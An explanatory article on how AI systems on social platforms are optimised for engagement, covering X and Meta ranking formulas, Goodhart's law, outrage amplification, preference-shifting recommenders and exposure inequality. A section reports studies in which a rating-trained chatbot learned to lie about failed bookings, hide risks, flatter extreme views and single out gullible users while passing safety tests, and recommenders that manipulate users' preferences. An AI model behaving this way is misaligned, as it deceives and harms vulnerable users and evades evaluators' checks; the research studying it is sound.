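# Objectives for AI systems on social platforms: designing for connection and prosocial outcomes instead of engagement

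## What a social platform's algorithm optimises

Users of social platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter) post far more than anyone could read, so the companies use AI systems to choose what each person sees. Engineers build or train each system to maximise some quantity, called its objective. On most platforms the objective is some mixture of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, watch time and return visits. Researchers and some companies have begun to ask what happens when the objective is something else, such as whether people keep up their friendships or grow less hostile to political opponents.

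On social platforms, AI ranks posts, recommends people, and takes part in conversation by drafting messages, moderating groups or, in the case of AI companions, being the other party. TikTok, for example, encourages users to import their phone contacts and their Facebook and Instagram friends, then uses those lists to suggest accounts to follow, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the US government's antitrust case against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. A badly ranked post wastes a few seconds of one reader's time, but an introduction involves two people who may want different things, and an AI that speaks for someone can mislead the person receiving the message. Ranking is the best documented of the three because X and Meta have both published accounts of how they do it.

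### One feed request, step by step

When someone opens X, the system first loads their recent activity and the list of accounts they follow, according to the documentation that X (2026) released with its code in May. It then gathers candidate posts by collecting recent posts from those accounts and searching the whole platform for posts by accounts the person doesn't follow. The search uses a pair of neural networks that engineers call "two towers". One network represents the user as a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. Training brings the two lists close together when the user is likely to engage with the post, so the search selects the posts whose numbers are nearest to the user's.

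The system next throws out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts. A larger neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions. Most are welcome ones, such as liking, replying, sharing, pausing over the post or following its author. Four are unwelcome: pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

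score = sum of (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

Unwelcome actions have negative weights. The system then makes two corrections, one to stop a single author from filling the feed and one to adjust the scores of strangers' posts. It sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones, and runs a final check for spam, violence and deleted posts.

Instagram's Explore page, which shows posts from accounts a user does not follow, works similarly. Meta (2023) describes how a lightweight model narrows thousands of candidates to the best hundred, which a heavier, more accurate model then scores. Meta's engineers call the scoring formula the value model and define it as "our approximation of the value that each media brings to a user".

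PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* noted that X left the weights out of the documentation when it first released this code in January 2026. X added them on 13 August. In December, Mick, a commentator who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, put a like at 0.708 points, a share at 20 and "not interested" at −55.72 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The table applies those weights to a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's video clip, using invented probabilities.

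| Action | Weight | Friend's photo: probability | Points | Stranger's clip: probability | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 0.30 | 0.2124 | 0.05 | 0.0354 |
| Share | 20 | 0.002 | 0.0400 | 0.02 | 0.4000 |
| Not interested | −55.72 | 0.001 | −0.0557 | 0.003 | −0.1672 |
| Score | | | 0.1967 | | 0.2682 |

The clip ranks higher, although the user is six times as likely to like the photo and three times as likely to reject the clip. Halving the weight on shares reverses the order for the same user and posts, with the photo scoring 0.177 and the clip 0.068.

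This is why Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, cared more about the weights than the code when Twitter first published its algorithm in 2023. He wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that ranking systems follow a well-known template, so it is more informative to see how a company defines engagement and what it counts most. He was pleased that the 2023 formula appeared to ignore involuntary behaviour such as pausing while scrolling, because rewarding pauses promotes material that people cannot help staring at. In 2026, however, X's list of predicted actions includes pausing.

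The weights also change, so a published formula describes only one month's version of the system. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that in August copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as a like. On Mick's figures, the ratio in December was about 28. Over the same months, the penalty for "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps.

Choosing the weights involves a second objective. At Meta, engineers name a goal metric, set limits on how far certain other metrics, called guardrails, may fall, and run an automated search that tests settings on live users, sometimes for more than a month. Engagement also affects the ranking before the final score, because the two-tower search for candidates learns from events such as likes. A designer who changes only the final weights is therefore re-sorting a shortlist already built from predictions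 of engagement.

### Why engagement is the default

Meta's word "approximation" is accurate because engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for an outcome that is hard to measure directly. No company can observe whether a post did its reader any good, but it can log within seconds whether the reader tapped on it, for every user and at almost no cost.

Meta also has a financial incentive to increase the time people spend on its platforms. Facebook and Instagram have always been free to use, and Meta makes its money by auctioning advertising slots in each user's feed. Its advertising revenue rose from $80 million in 2009 to $161 billion in 2024, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia. The number of slots depends on how many posts people scroll past and on the ad load, the share of those posts that are ads. Raising the ad load reduces engagement slightly.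 A group of Facebook users to whom Meta showed no ads spent only 7% more time there. Meta therefore sets the ad load for each person, tracking among other things whether ads make them use the app less. At any given ad load, Meta has more slots to sell when people spend more time in the feed. Meta offers ad-free subscriptions in Europe for €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 in the apps, but fewer than 0.01% of users have taken them.

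The big feeds use more than clicks to rank posts. On its transparency site, Meta lists the main predictions, out of more than 100, that go into ranking posts from a Facebook user's friends, groups and pages. One is how likely the user is to find a post worth their time, which Meta learns by surveying people. This is a non-engagement signal, meaning evidence of value other than engagement. Another prediction, that a post will draw an angry reaction, lowers the post's position. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula of 2018 was an earlier attempt to make the score favour friends. Still, Meta sorts its predictions into three groups by how well they indicate value, and the survey-based one is in the middle group, below predictions of clicks, shares and viewing time.

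### Goodhart's law

A proxy that is sound when a company adopts it can be poor a year later. This is usually called Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation in the 1970s about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down once officials used them to set policy.

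Part of the drift needs no bad faith from anyone. Think of a post's score as the sum of two unrelated things, its worth to the reader and its pull, meaning whatever makes people click regardless of worth, such as a cliffhanger or a shocking thumbnail. If both follow bell curves, then for a post whose score lies a given distance above the average,

expected worth above average = score above average × (variance of worth) ÷ (variance of worth + variance of pull)

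where variance measures how much a quantity differs from post to post. With equal variances, a post that scores 4 points above average owes 2 of them to worth and 2 to pull. The proxy does carry information, and a feed sorted by it beats a random one. But a ranking system shows people only the top of the list, which is where the most pull has collected.

Authors then learn what scores well. If their efforts triple the variance of pull without changing the distribution of worth, a 4-point post now has, on average, 1 point of worth and 3 of pull, though the dashboard shows the same score as before.

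X has had this problem with replies. On Mick's reading, a reply between two people who follow each other is worth 20 points, which gives authors a good reason to solicit replies. In November 2026 X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to its description of the reply label, predicted replies no longer count towards the rank of a post with that label. Mick could not confirm that this change was in effect. Even if it is, the label is another measurement that authors can try to work around.

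### Where the feeds stand in 2026

Content from friends is now a small part of what these systems rank. Americans spend 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing it. Most of the rest goes to short videos by strangers, which AI selects. The percentages come from two Meta exhibits in the antitrust case, internal breakdowns of time spent in each app in January 2025, which the US District Court for the District of Columbia cites in its opinion. Two years earlier, the shares were 22% and 11%, according to a chart that Meta showed at the start of the trial and that Dazed's *Social media is no longer social* (2025) recounts. Some retellings, including the Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026), wrongly apply the figures to accounts that people follow as well as friends. The court applies them only to friends and uses a separate term,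 "connected content", for posts from accounts a user has either friended or followed.

Meta had a reason to want these numbers low, because its defence was that it competes with TikTok and YouTube for attention. Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains that the case, which Meta won, depended on whether it holds a monopoly now, not whether it held one in the past. IPPR, a British think tank with the opposite leaning, wants a public-service alternative to the commercial platforms and provides an independent check. For its report *Revealed* (2026), pollsters asked 1,000 people in the UK to classify the top four posts in the feed they use most. Only 18% of the posts came from someone they knew, against 35% from influencers, public figures or recommendations and 29% from adverts and brands. The survey counted posts rather than minutes and covered several platforms, but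 its results are similar to Meta's.

The court's account spreads responsibility for this beyond the engagement objective. Smartphones made group texting easy, mobile data became fast enough for video, and AI became good at finding strangers' videos that people would rather watch than read a dull update from a school acquaintance. Friend lists became outdated. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018, and Meta copied it. People also became less interested in posting in public, which left less for any feed to show. One internal Meta document described the company as running out of friends' posts, and another judged it "almost impossible" to show more of them. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reported that X began to favour such replies in July 2026. A ranking formula can only sort what people post, so a change like this can help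 only where those replies exist.

danah boyd, who helped to establish the term "social network sites" among academics in 2007, puts more of the weight on what platforms reward. In 2026, boyd (2026), in *Social Media Is Now Parasocial Media*, argued that the old name no longer fits. A parasocial relationship is one-sided: a person follows someone with an audience, who does not know that the person exists. Most people who logged in twenty years ago posted, because they were making a place to spend time with others; most now scroll through material that a small minority produces with the algorithm in mind. People can still write for their "15 friends", in a passage that Sippey (2026), in *Social Media is Now Parasocial Media*, quotes, but they cannot tell whether those friends will see it. If that is right, the shortage of friends' posts is partly the feed's own product, since few people keep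 writing for readers who may never be shown the result. The court's evidence does not rule this out. It found that the new reluctance to post was both a cause of the other changes and an effect of them.

The design professor Ruby Thelot disputes that social media has got worse, arguing in an article published by the investment firm a16z that people use it more than ever and report being satisfied, according to 404 Media's *A16z Says You Actually Love Social Media, Enshittification Isn’t Real*. The claim about use relies on the proxy in dispute. Reported satisfaction deserves more attention because it is at least a different kind of evidence from time spent.

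Meanwhile, much of the socialising has moved elsewhere. *Towards a Post-Social Media Studies* (2026), by Petter Törnberg and Richard Rogers of the University of Amsterdam, describes social media as splitting into broadcasting platforms, semi-private spaces such as group chats, and AI chatbots. According to MediaCat's summary, *‘Social media is now three distinct categories’*, likes and comments count for less on the broadcasting platforms than passive measures such as watch time, rewatching and brief pauses. The paper also compares the 52% of Americans who reported talking to chatbots in 2025 with the 35% who posted on Facebook. This comparison slightly favours chatbots because it combines all of them but includes only one social platform, and the Prosocial Design Network dates the posting figure to 2023.

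*After the Feed*, a May 2026 report by the organisation New_ Public, goes further and expects a chat with an AI agent to replace the feed as the place where people find out what is happening. Angelica Quicksey, one of the report's authors, told Johnson in *We Don’t Have to Build the Filter Bubble of One* that the danger is that each person ends up with information so closely tailored to them that they share none of it with anyone else. The report proposes many small spaces, which cheap software now makes affordable, with human stewards to welcome newcomers and settle quarrels. Because attention is easy to fake in such a world and trust is scarce, the report would base reputation much more on things like two years of thoughtful contributions to a community than on follower counts. Stewards burn out, but Quicksey is wary of handing their routine work to an AI. She told Johnson that research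 on call centres found that staff who were left with only the hard cases burned out faster, because the easy ones had given them a rest.

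## How maximising engagement leads to manipulation

A feed can manipulate people without anyone at the company intending it. Training pushes an AI system towards whatever raises its objective, and some of the things that raise engagement bypass the user's judgement. The system may exploit users' impulses, promote hostile posts because people react to them, or change users so that they become easier to engage. A reviewer has to check for each separately. For example, asking users what they think of a feed can expose one that exploits their impulses, but may miss one that has changed what they want.

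### Playing on impulse

Many people regret the time they spend on social platforms. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that this could happen even if a platform's owners wanted only to make users happy and did not put advertising revenue first. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the chips or was hoping that someone would take them away.

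Suppose a company is choosing between two feeds. Viewing each item takes time that would otherwise be worth 0.6 to the user, in the same units as the value they get from the item.

| | Value per item | Items viewed | Total value | Cost in time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed X | 1.0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Feed Y | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 12 | −6 |

A company that judges by engagement picks Y, which keeps people on the app four times as long but leaves them worse off than if they had never opened it.

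To explain why anyone would keep scrolling through Feed Y, Kleinberg and his co-authors split the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and its view counts as what the user really wants. After each item there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more. There is also a probability p, which they call "moreishness", that the item hooks system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next item whatever system 2 would prefer. If an item is worth v on average while system 2 is interested and nothing afterwards, and its time costs W, then

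expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the items they sat through afterwards. Feed X has q = 0.8 and p = 0, so the user watches five items and leaves. Feed Y fits the model if the user wants six items, worth 1.0 each, and then sits through 14 more that are worth nothing.

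System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and it knows what system 1 is like, so someone who knew what Feed Y would do to them would stay away. The next table shows Feed X as its moreishness increases and everything else stays the same.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 8.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 (a visit would cost 0.4, so the user quits) |

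On the company's dashboard, every change looks like an improvement until the user abruptly leaves. Engagement peaks at about 8.3 items, the point where the visit has become worthless to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies. Feed Y lies beyond that peak, so it can last only while users misjudge how long they will stay, though that may be long enough to win a two-week trial.

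Moreish content is not always bad for people. If the items that appeal to system 1 are also more enjoyable, engagement and net value can rise together for a while before they diverge. Engagement can also be a misleading measure when people aren't acting on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that answers their question. Engagement is a good guide to value when no item is very moreish and all are worth roughly the same. A company cannot tell from session lengths whether these conditions hold, because sessions get longer both when people want more and when they can't stop.

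A platform can survey people after sessions of different lengths to see how satisfaction changes. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater than p. The platform can also ask people how much they wanted to watch and compare their answers with the logs. If they wanted five items and watched eight, p/(1 − p) is 3 and p is 0.75. Surveys yield far less data than clicks do, so Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest using them to decide how far to trust engagement, rather than as a replacement for it. Minimising regretted time would be a poor objective, because people who never open the app have no regretted time. These results are theoretical, and how moreish a real feed is has to be measured.

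### Promoting hostility

Ranking formulas favour posts that draw reactions, and few posts do so as reliably as those about the other political side. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that, across nearly 3 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress, users shared posts about the opposing group twice as often as posts about their own. This does not on its own show that the algorithm is responsible, since people may see angry posts because they chose to follow angry accounts.

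Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, designed a study to separate the two. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States who each followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order. They reported what emotions each tweet's author expressed, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the slant, whether the author was hostile to the opposing side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

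The table shows how the tweets the algorithm chose differed from the chronological ones. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings varied among the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Author is hostile to the opposing side | not asked | +0.24 |
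| Tweet is partisan | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | not asked | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed, and 46% attacked the opposing side, compared with 38%. The authors of the tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more sadness and anxiety. Readers reported feeling more of every emotion the survey covered, including happiness, which rose by 0.12. The pattern was the same when GPT-4, a language model, judged the tweets' text in place of the readers.

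They then built a third timeline from the same tweets, about 20 per person, using the ten that each person said they most wanted to see. This is called ranking by stated preference. Authors and readers were happier and less angry, sad and anxious than with the tweets selected by the algorithm. The tweets were also less partisan, and fewer were hostile.

Most of that improvement came from showing people fewer tweets from their political opponents. Opponents wrote 16% of the political tweets shown by Twitter's algorithm, compared with 11% in the chronological feed. Ranking by stated preference cut tweets from opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, but left about as many attacks on the other side as before. It did not significantly change how readers felt about either side. A designer who adopted this ranking could end up with a more pleasant echo chamber. Favouring less hostile tweets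 when several tied on stated preference was a small change that seemed to help, greatly reducing hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

Nobody used this third timeline. It was an exploratory re-sorting of 20 tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, whereas a real platform could search millions of posts for civil ones by opponents. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also reported their feelings straight after each tweet, and these feelings may fade. Guess and colleagues, who changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for up to three months, found no significant effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. But the comparison with the chronological feed may understate the algorithm's effect. People who post learn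 what the algorithm rewards, as publishers and political parties did when they turned to outrage after Facebook's 2018 change, so the chronological feed fills with angrier posts too.

A reviewer can use the same method without the company's help by comparing what the algorithm shows with the posts it had to choose from, and asking users about both. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, did something similar with 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label posts for 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and social order. They then compared the results with each user's stated values using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. Posts from accounts that people followed scored 0.30, so people had chosen accounts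 that broadly shared their values. The values that the algorithm promoted among those posts scored −0.15.

The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts to argue. Among Democrats, the values in the posts they replied to correlated slightly negatively with their own. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but in the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a like. Users who argued with a post would then see more posts like it. The evidence for this loop is thin, since it rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, with no experiment. X could test it by lowering the weight on replies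 for a random group of users and seeing whether the mismatch shrinks.

### The objection that users want this

A platform can reply, with some justification, that it only gives people what they choose. Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news* (Dolan, 2025) describes an analysis of millions of posts on seven platforms that differ in their politics and ranking. Researchers investigating the claim that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to extremist channels found that many viewers had arrived through subscriptions or links from other sites.

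But people in the study by Milli and colleagues barely preferred the engagement algorithm's choices to chronological ones, and for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. If the algorithm simply served their wishes, they should have clearly preferred its choices. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so they were spending that extra time without getting the political tweets they wanted. The X study is even stronger evidence against the objection, because the algorithm departed from values that people had expressed both in a survey and in their choice of whom to follow. People also don't seem to miss the hostility, since a two-month field test found that a feed with less toxic material from extreme users was no less enjoyable, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds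 cut exposure to toxic content* (2026).

The objection does hold for tweets that attack the reader's opponents, because people kept those when they could choose tweet by tweet. A designer who wants fewer of them has to argue from their effects on other people, not from what users want.

Ranking also partly shapes what users want. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, model this as a feedback loop in which the algorithm responds to users and users respond to the algorithm. If the loop changes what people want, a survey can't settle whether they have been manipulated, because they would report being satisfied.

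### Changing the user

A system that predicts clicks can become more accurate because it learns more about its users or because its users become more predictable. Research on the second possibility grew out of work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. If the reward is the number of clicks in a month, a recommendation that the user doesn't click today can still increase the reward by making them click more next week.

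In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether designers could prevent this by training a system on immediate reward alone. They used a simple repeated game in which "cooperating" loses half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. A system trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did. But many systems cooperated once the researchers added population-based training, a common technique that runs many copies of a system and repeatedly replaces the worst with copies of the best. The reward had not changed, but selection favoured copies that were earning points from their earlier moves. In a simulated news service, the same technique made users' interests drift faster and further.

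Even if a recommender looks only one click ahead, it can regain a long-term incentive from the way a company's engineers choose between versions of it. Picking the version with the best retention after three months could have this effect. Krueger et al. tried to remove the incentive by repeatedly moving each system to a different copy of its environment, so that it could not benefit later from changes it had made. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

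Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, showed what such a strategy might look like. Their system recommended a sequence of 30 political articles to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes people keener on articles from their own side. With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out their leanings. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not try to polarise centrists, since it could not gain by doing so.

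The polarising effect was built into the simulation, so the result is evidence that a system can learn to exploit such an effect, not that any real feed does. Training kept arriving at the polarising strategy, even though a crude rule that tried sources at random and then stuck with the most successful earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans also define "user tampering" in a way that a reviewer can test for. The reviewer trains the same algorithm twice, once in a normal simulation and once in one where recommendations cannot affect what users want. If the two versions ever recommend different things in the same situation, the first is exploiting its influence over users.

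Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wanted a check that companies could run on their own logs before a launch. They train a model on past behaviour to predict how people's preferences would move under a new recommender, then compare this with a baseline that seems safe, such as how preferences would drift if recommendations were random. The gap between them is

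shift = sum over items chosen of (value to the user the feed produces − value to the same user under the baseline)

Suppose a feed leads someone to watch ten political clips, and by then they value each one at 0.9. If they would have valued each clip at only 0.4 without the feed's influence, the shift is 10 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 5. A shift near zero means they would have liked the feed about as much anyway.

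In simulations, a recommender that used reinforcement learning scored 35% worse on the measure than one that looked only at the next click. The next-click recommender scored 40% worse than one that the researchers had penalised for shifting preferences, which still generated engagement. So short-sighted recommenders also shift people's preferences, but less. The baseline is debatable, since people change their minds for good reasons and a feed that introduced someone to a lifelong hobby would also score badly. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat a large shift as a reason to investigate, not as proof of harm. At the time, nobody had measured how much unwanted shifting real recommenders cause.

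### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

The same incentive arises when developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model from Meta. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the conversations with good ratings and away from those with bad ones.

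Within a few rounds, the chatbot was behaving badly in all four settings. As a therapist, it encouraged people who were tempted by drugs or violence. As a booking assistant whose booking tool had failed, it told customers that the booking had gone through. When people asked whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks. In political conversations, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

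These users all rewarded bad answers, which most real people would not do, so the researchers reduced the share of such users to 2% in the therapy setting. The background text for these users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sound advice. It could still identify them when the text did not describe them as gullible. Maximising ratings favours this kind of personalisation because no single way of answering would earn top ratings from both groups.

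The usual defences did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Safety examples barely reduced it, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, though they did improve the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking customers out of their trips instead. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

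Larger models of up to 27 billion parameters also became harmful under this training. However, models played the users, and their reactions may differ from those of real people. Such training is plausible. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new user feedback, and cites OpenAI's 2025 disclosure of a sycophancy problem. The commercial incentive is clearest in companion apps, some of which resist when a user tries to say goodbye.

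*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalised models but warns of the long-term version of this problem, which it calls "preference laundering". In this scenario, a model would gradually steer what its user wants towards something of commercial or political value, and then appear to be serving the user's own wishes. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

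Researchers have begun to measure manipulation in people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the US, the UK and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people's beliefs and decisions change. Some of the decisions had real stakes. Both measures are useful because a model may try to manipulate people and fail, or may change their minds by fair argument.

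Averages from such a study could still miss the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 people has a 36% chance of including none of them, and even in a large sample, averaging shrinks an effect on them to a fiftieth of its size. A reviewer can do better by giving the chatbot pairs of users who differ only in signs of dependence or gullibility, and comparing its answers. Williams and colleagues also recommend inspecting conversations from the training data, which only the developer can do, because the cues that trigger the behaviour may not appear in anyone else's test.

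## How maximising engagement leaves people out

A recommender can leave people out even if it has no rules about them. LinkedIn once matched candidates to jobs partly by how likely they were to apply or to answer a recruiter. Men tend to pursue openings more aggressively, so the system referred more men than women, according to VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm*.

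Small differences like this can grow, because people can only click on what a system shows them. Someone who draws clicks early gets shown more, which brings more clicks, more followers and more data about who likes them. The system has little data about newcomers, and its objective doesn't reward gathering more.

Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated this loop with equally talented users in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*. Over 30 simulated days, 1,000 users posted and responded to posts picked at random from their 12-post feeds. The researchers compared several ways of ranking the feed. The last column gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same exposure and close to 1 when one person gets nearly all of it.

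| Feed | Creators ever shown | Posts ever shown | Gini across creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 99.6% | 38.5% | 0.32 |
| Most popular first | 29.2% | 1.8% | 0.85 |
| Liked by similar users | 100% | 99.4% | 0.26 |
| Followed accounts favoured, newest first | nearly 100% | 93.1% | 0.37 |
| Followed accounts favoured, most popular first | nearly 100% | 74.3% | 0.73 |

Ranking by popularity hid 71% of creators completely, even though all posts were equally good. A post's popularity after two hours predicted its later exposure almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.98). In the last row, nearly every creator appears at least once, but the best-connected 5% reached a much larger share of users than when the newest posts came first, by up to 40 percentage points.

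The feed based on similar users, a method called collaborative filtering, did well here partly because the simulated users had no tastes. Real collaborative filtering systems often show popular items too much. In longer simulations, more creators also appeared in feeds at least once.

### Minorities in people recommenders

A people recommender suggests people to befriend, follow, date or meet. Each accepted suggestion changes the network that produces the next ones, so an early gap between groups can widen. How it develops depends largely on homophily, the tendency to connect with one's own kind. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, measure it as

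homophily = share of a group's links that stay inside the group − group's share of all users

If a group makes up 30% of users and keeps 72% of its links inside the group, its homophily is 0.42. A negative figure means the group's members mostly connect with outsiders.

Fabbri and colleagues took a network of 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and rewired some of the links to create minorities that varied in size and homophily, the tendency to connect with members of one's own group. They then simulated 20 rounds of recommendations. In each round, a random fifth of users received three friend-of-friend suggestions and accepted one on average. Homophilic minorities received more than their share of the recommendations, and this advantage grew over the rounds. A minority that mostly connected with outsiders received slightly less than its share.

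How much the gap widened depended heavily on the algorithm and hardly at all on how users chose among the suggestions. Collaborative filtering widened the gap quickly and then levelled off. SALSA, the method behind Twitter's "Who to Follow", was still widening it after 20 rounds. A simpler method that gives less weight to very well-connected users widened it little more than picking friends of friends at random did.

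A minority can gain exposure as a group while most of its members lose it. In the network with a homophilic minority of 10%, the best-connected 1% of that minority received more than 75% of its exposure after only five rounds. A reviewer who looked only at the group's total exposure would have seen an increase and missed this concentration.

Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Link recommendations*, looked instead at which users become most prominent. They simulated artificial networks of 1,000 users, usually with a 30% minority. In each of 30 rounds, every user linked to the first user the algorithm suggested and dropped an existing link at random. They measured the minority's visibility as its share of the top 10% of users by PageRank, which scores users highly when other high-scoring users link to them.

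| Algorithm | Whom it suggests | Inequality in followers | Minority's visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised PageRank, Who to Follow, two hops | People reachable through the user's existing links | Rises | Mostly unchanged, with more large losses than gains |
| Common-followed | People who follow the same accounts | Rises | Often changes sharply, up or down |
| Node2Vec | People with a similar position in the network | Falls | Changes a little, up or down |

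The three algorithms in the first row disadvantaged minorities most when each group linked mainly to the other. They also strengthened links to the majority when the two groups were equally homophilic, but could favour the minority when it was more homophilic than the majority. Fabbri and colleagues likewise found that the minority gained in a network where both groups were homophilic but the minority was more so. When the majority linked mostly to the minority, smaller minorities generally lost more than larger ones. A designer therefore has to test an algorithm on a network like their own. Ferrara and colleagues did not check their results against real data, and assumed that all five algorithms gave equally relevant suggestions.

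Both simulations also leave out friendships that people form without an algorithm. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) included these in *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, where newcomers met strangers and then those strangers' friends. Suggesting friends of friends at first made people's numbers of connections more equal, but later made them much less equal. The effect could persist after the suggestions stopped, because people kept meeting others through the links the algorithm had created. A short trial could therefore show inequality falling and miss the larger rise that follows.

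There is less evidence from real platforms. After Twitter introduced "Who to Follow" in 2010, users of all kinds gained followers, but the most popular gained the most, according to a study that both Zhang and colleagues and Ferrara and colleagues cite. The two groups disagree about another study of Flickr and Tumblr. Zhang and colleagues report that recommended links there were less biased towards popular users than links people made themselves, while Ferrara and colleagues cite it as evidence that recommendations favour the popular.

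### Crowding

Showing users mostly popular people can also fail the users who want to meet them. Suppose 100 people each request one introduction on a platform. Its 10 popular members can answer three requests each, and its 50 less popular members accept half of the requests they get.

| Where the requests go | Conversations | Members who receive no request | Gini of requests received |
|---|---|---|---|
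| All 100 to the popular members | 30 | 50 | 0.83 |
| All 100 to the less popular members | 50 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 30 to the popular members, 70 to the others | 65 | 0 | 0.23 |

Sending everyone to the popular members leaves 70 people without an answer. Spreading the requests among the other members does better as long as they accept more than 30%. The third plan is best, but the recommender has to keep track of how many requests each person can answer. A company that counts requests as engagement would count 100 under every plan. It might even prefer the first plan, since people may be keener to write to someone popular.

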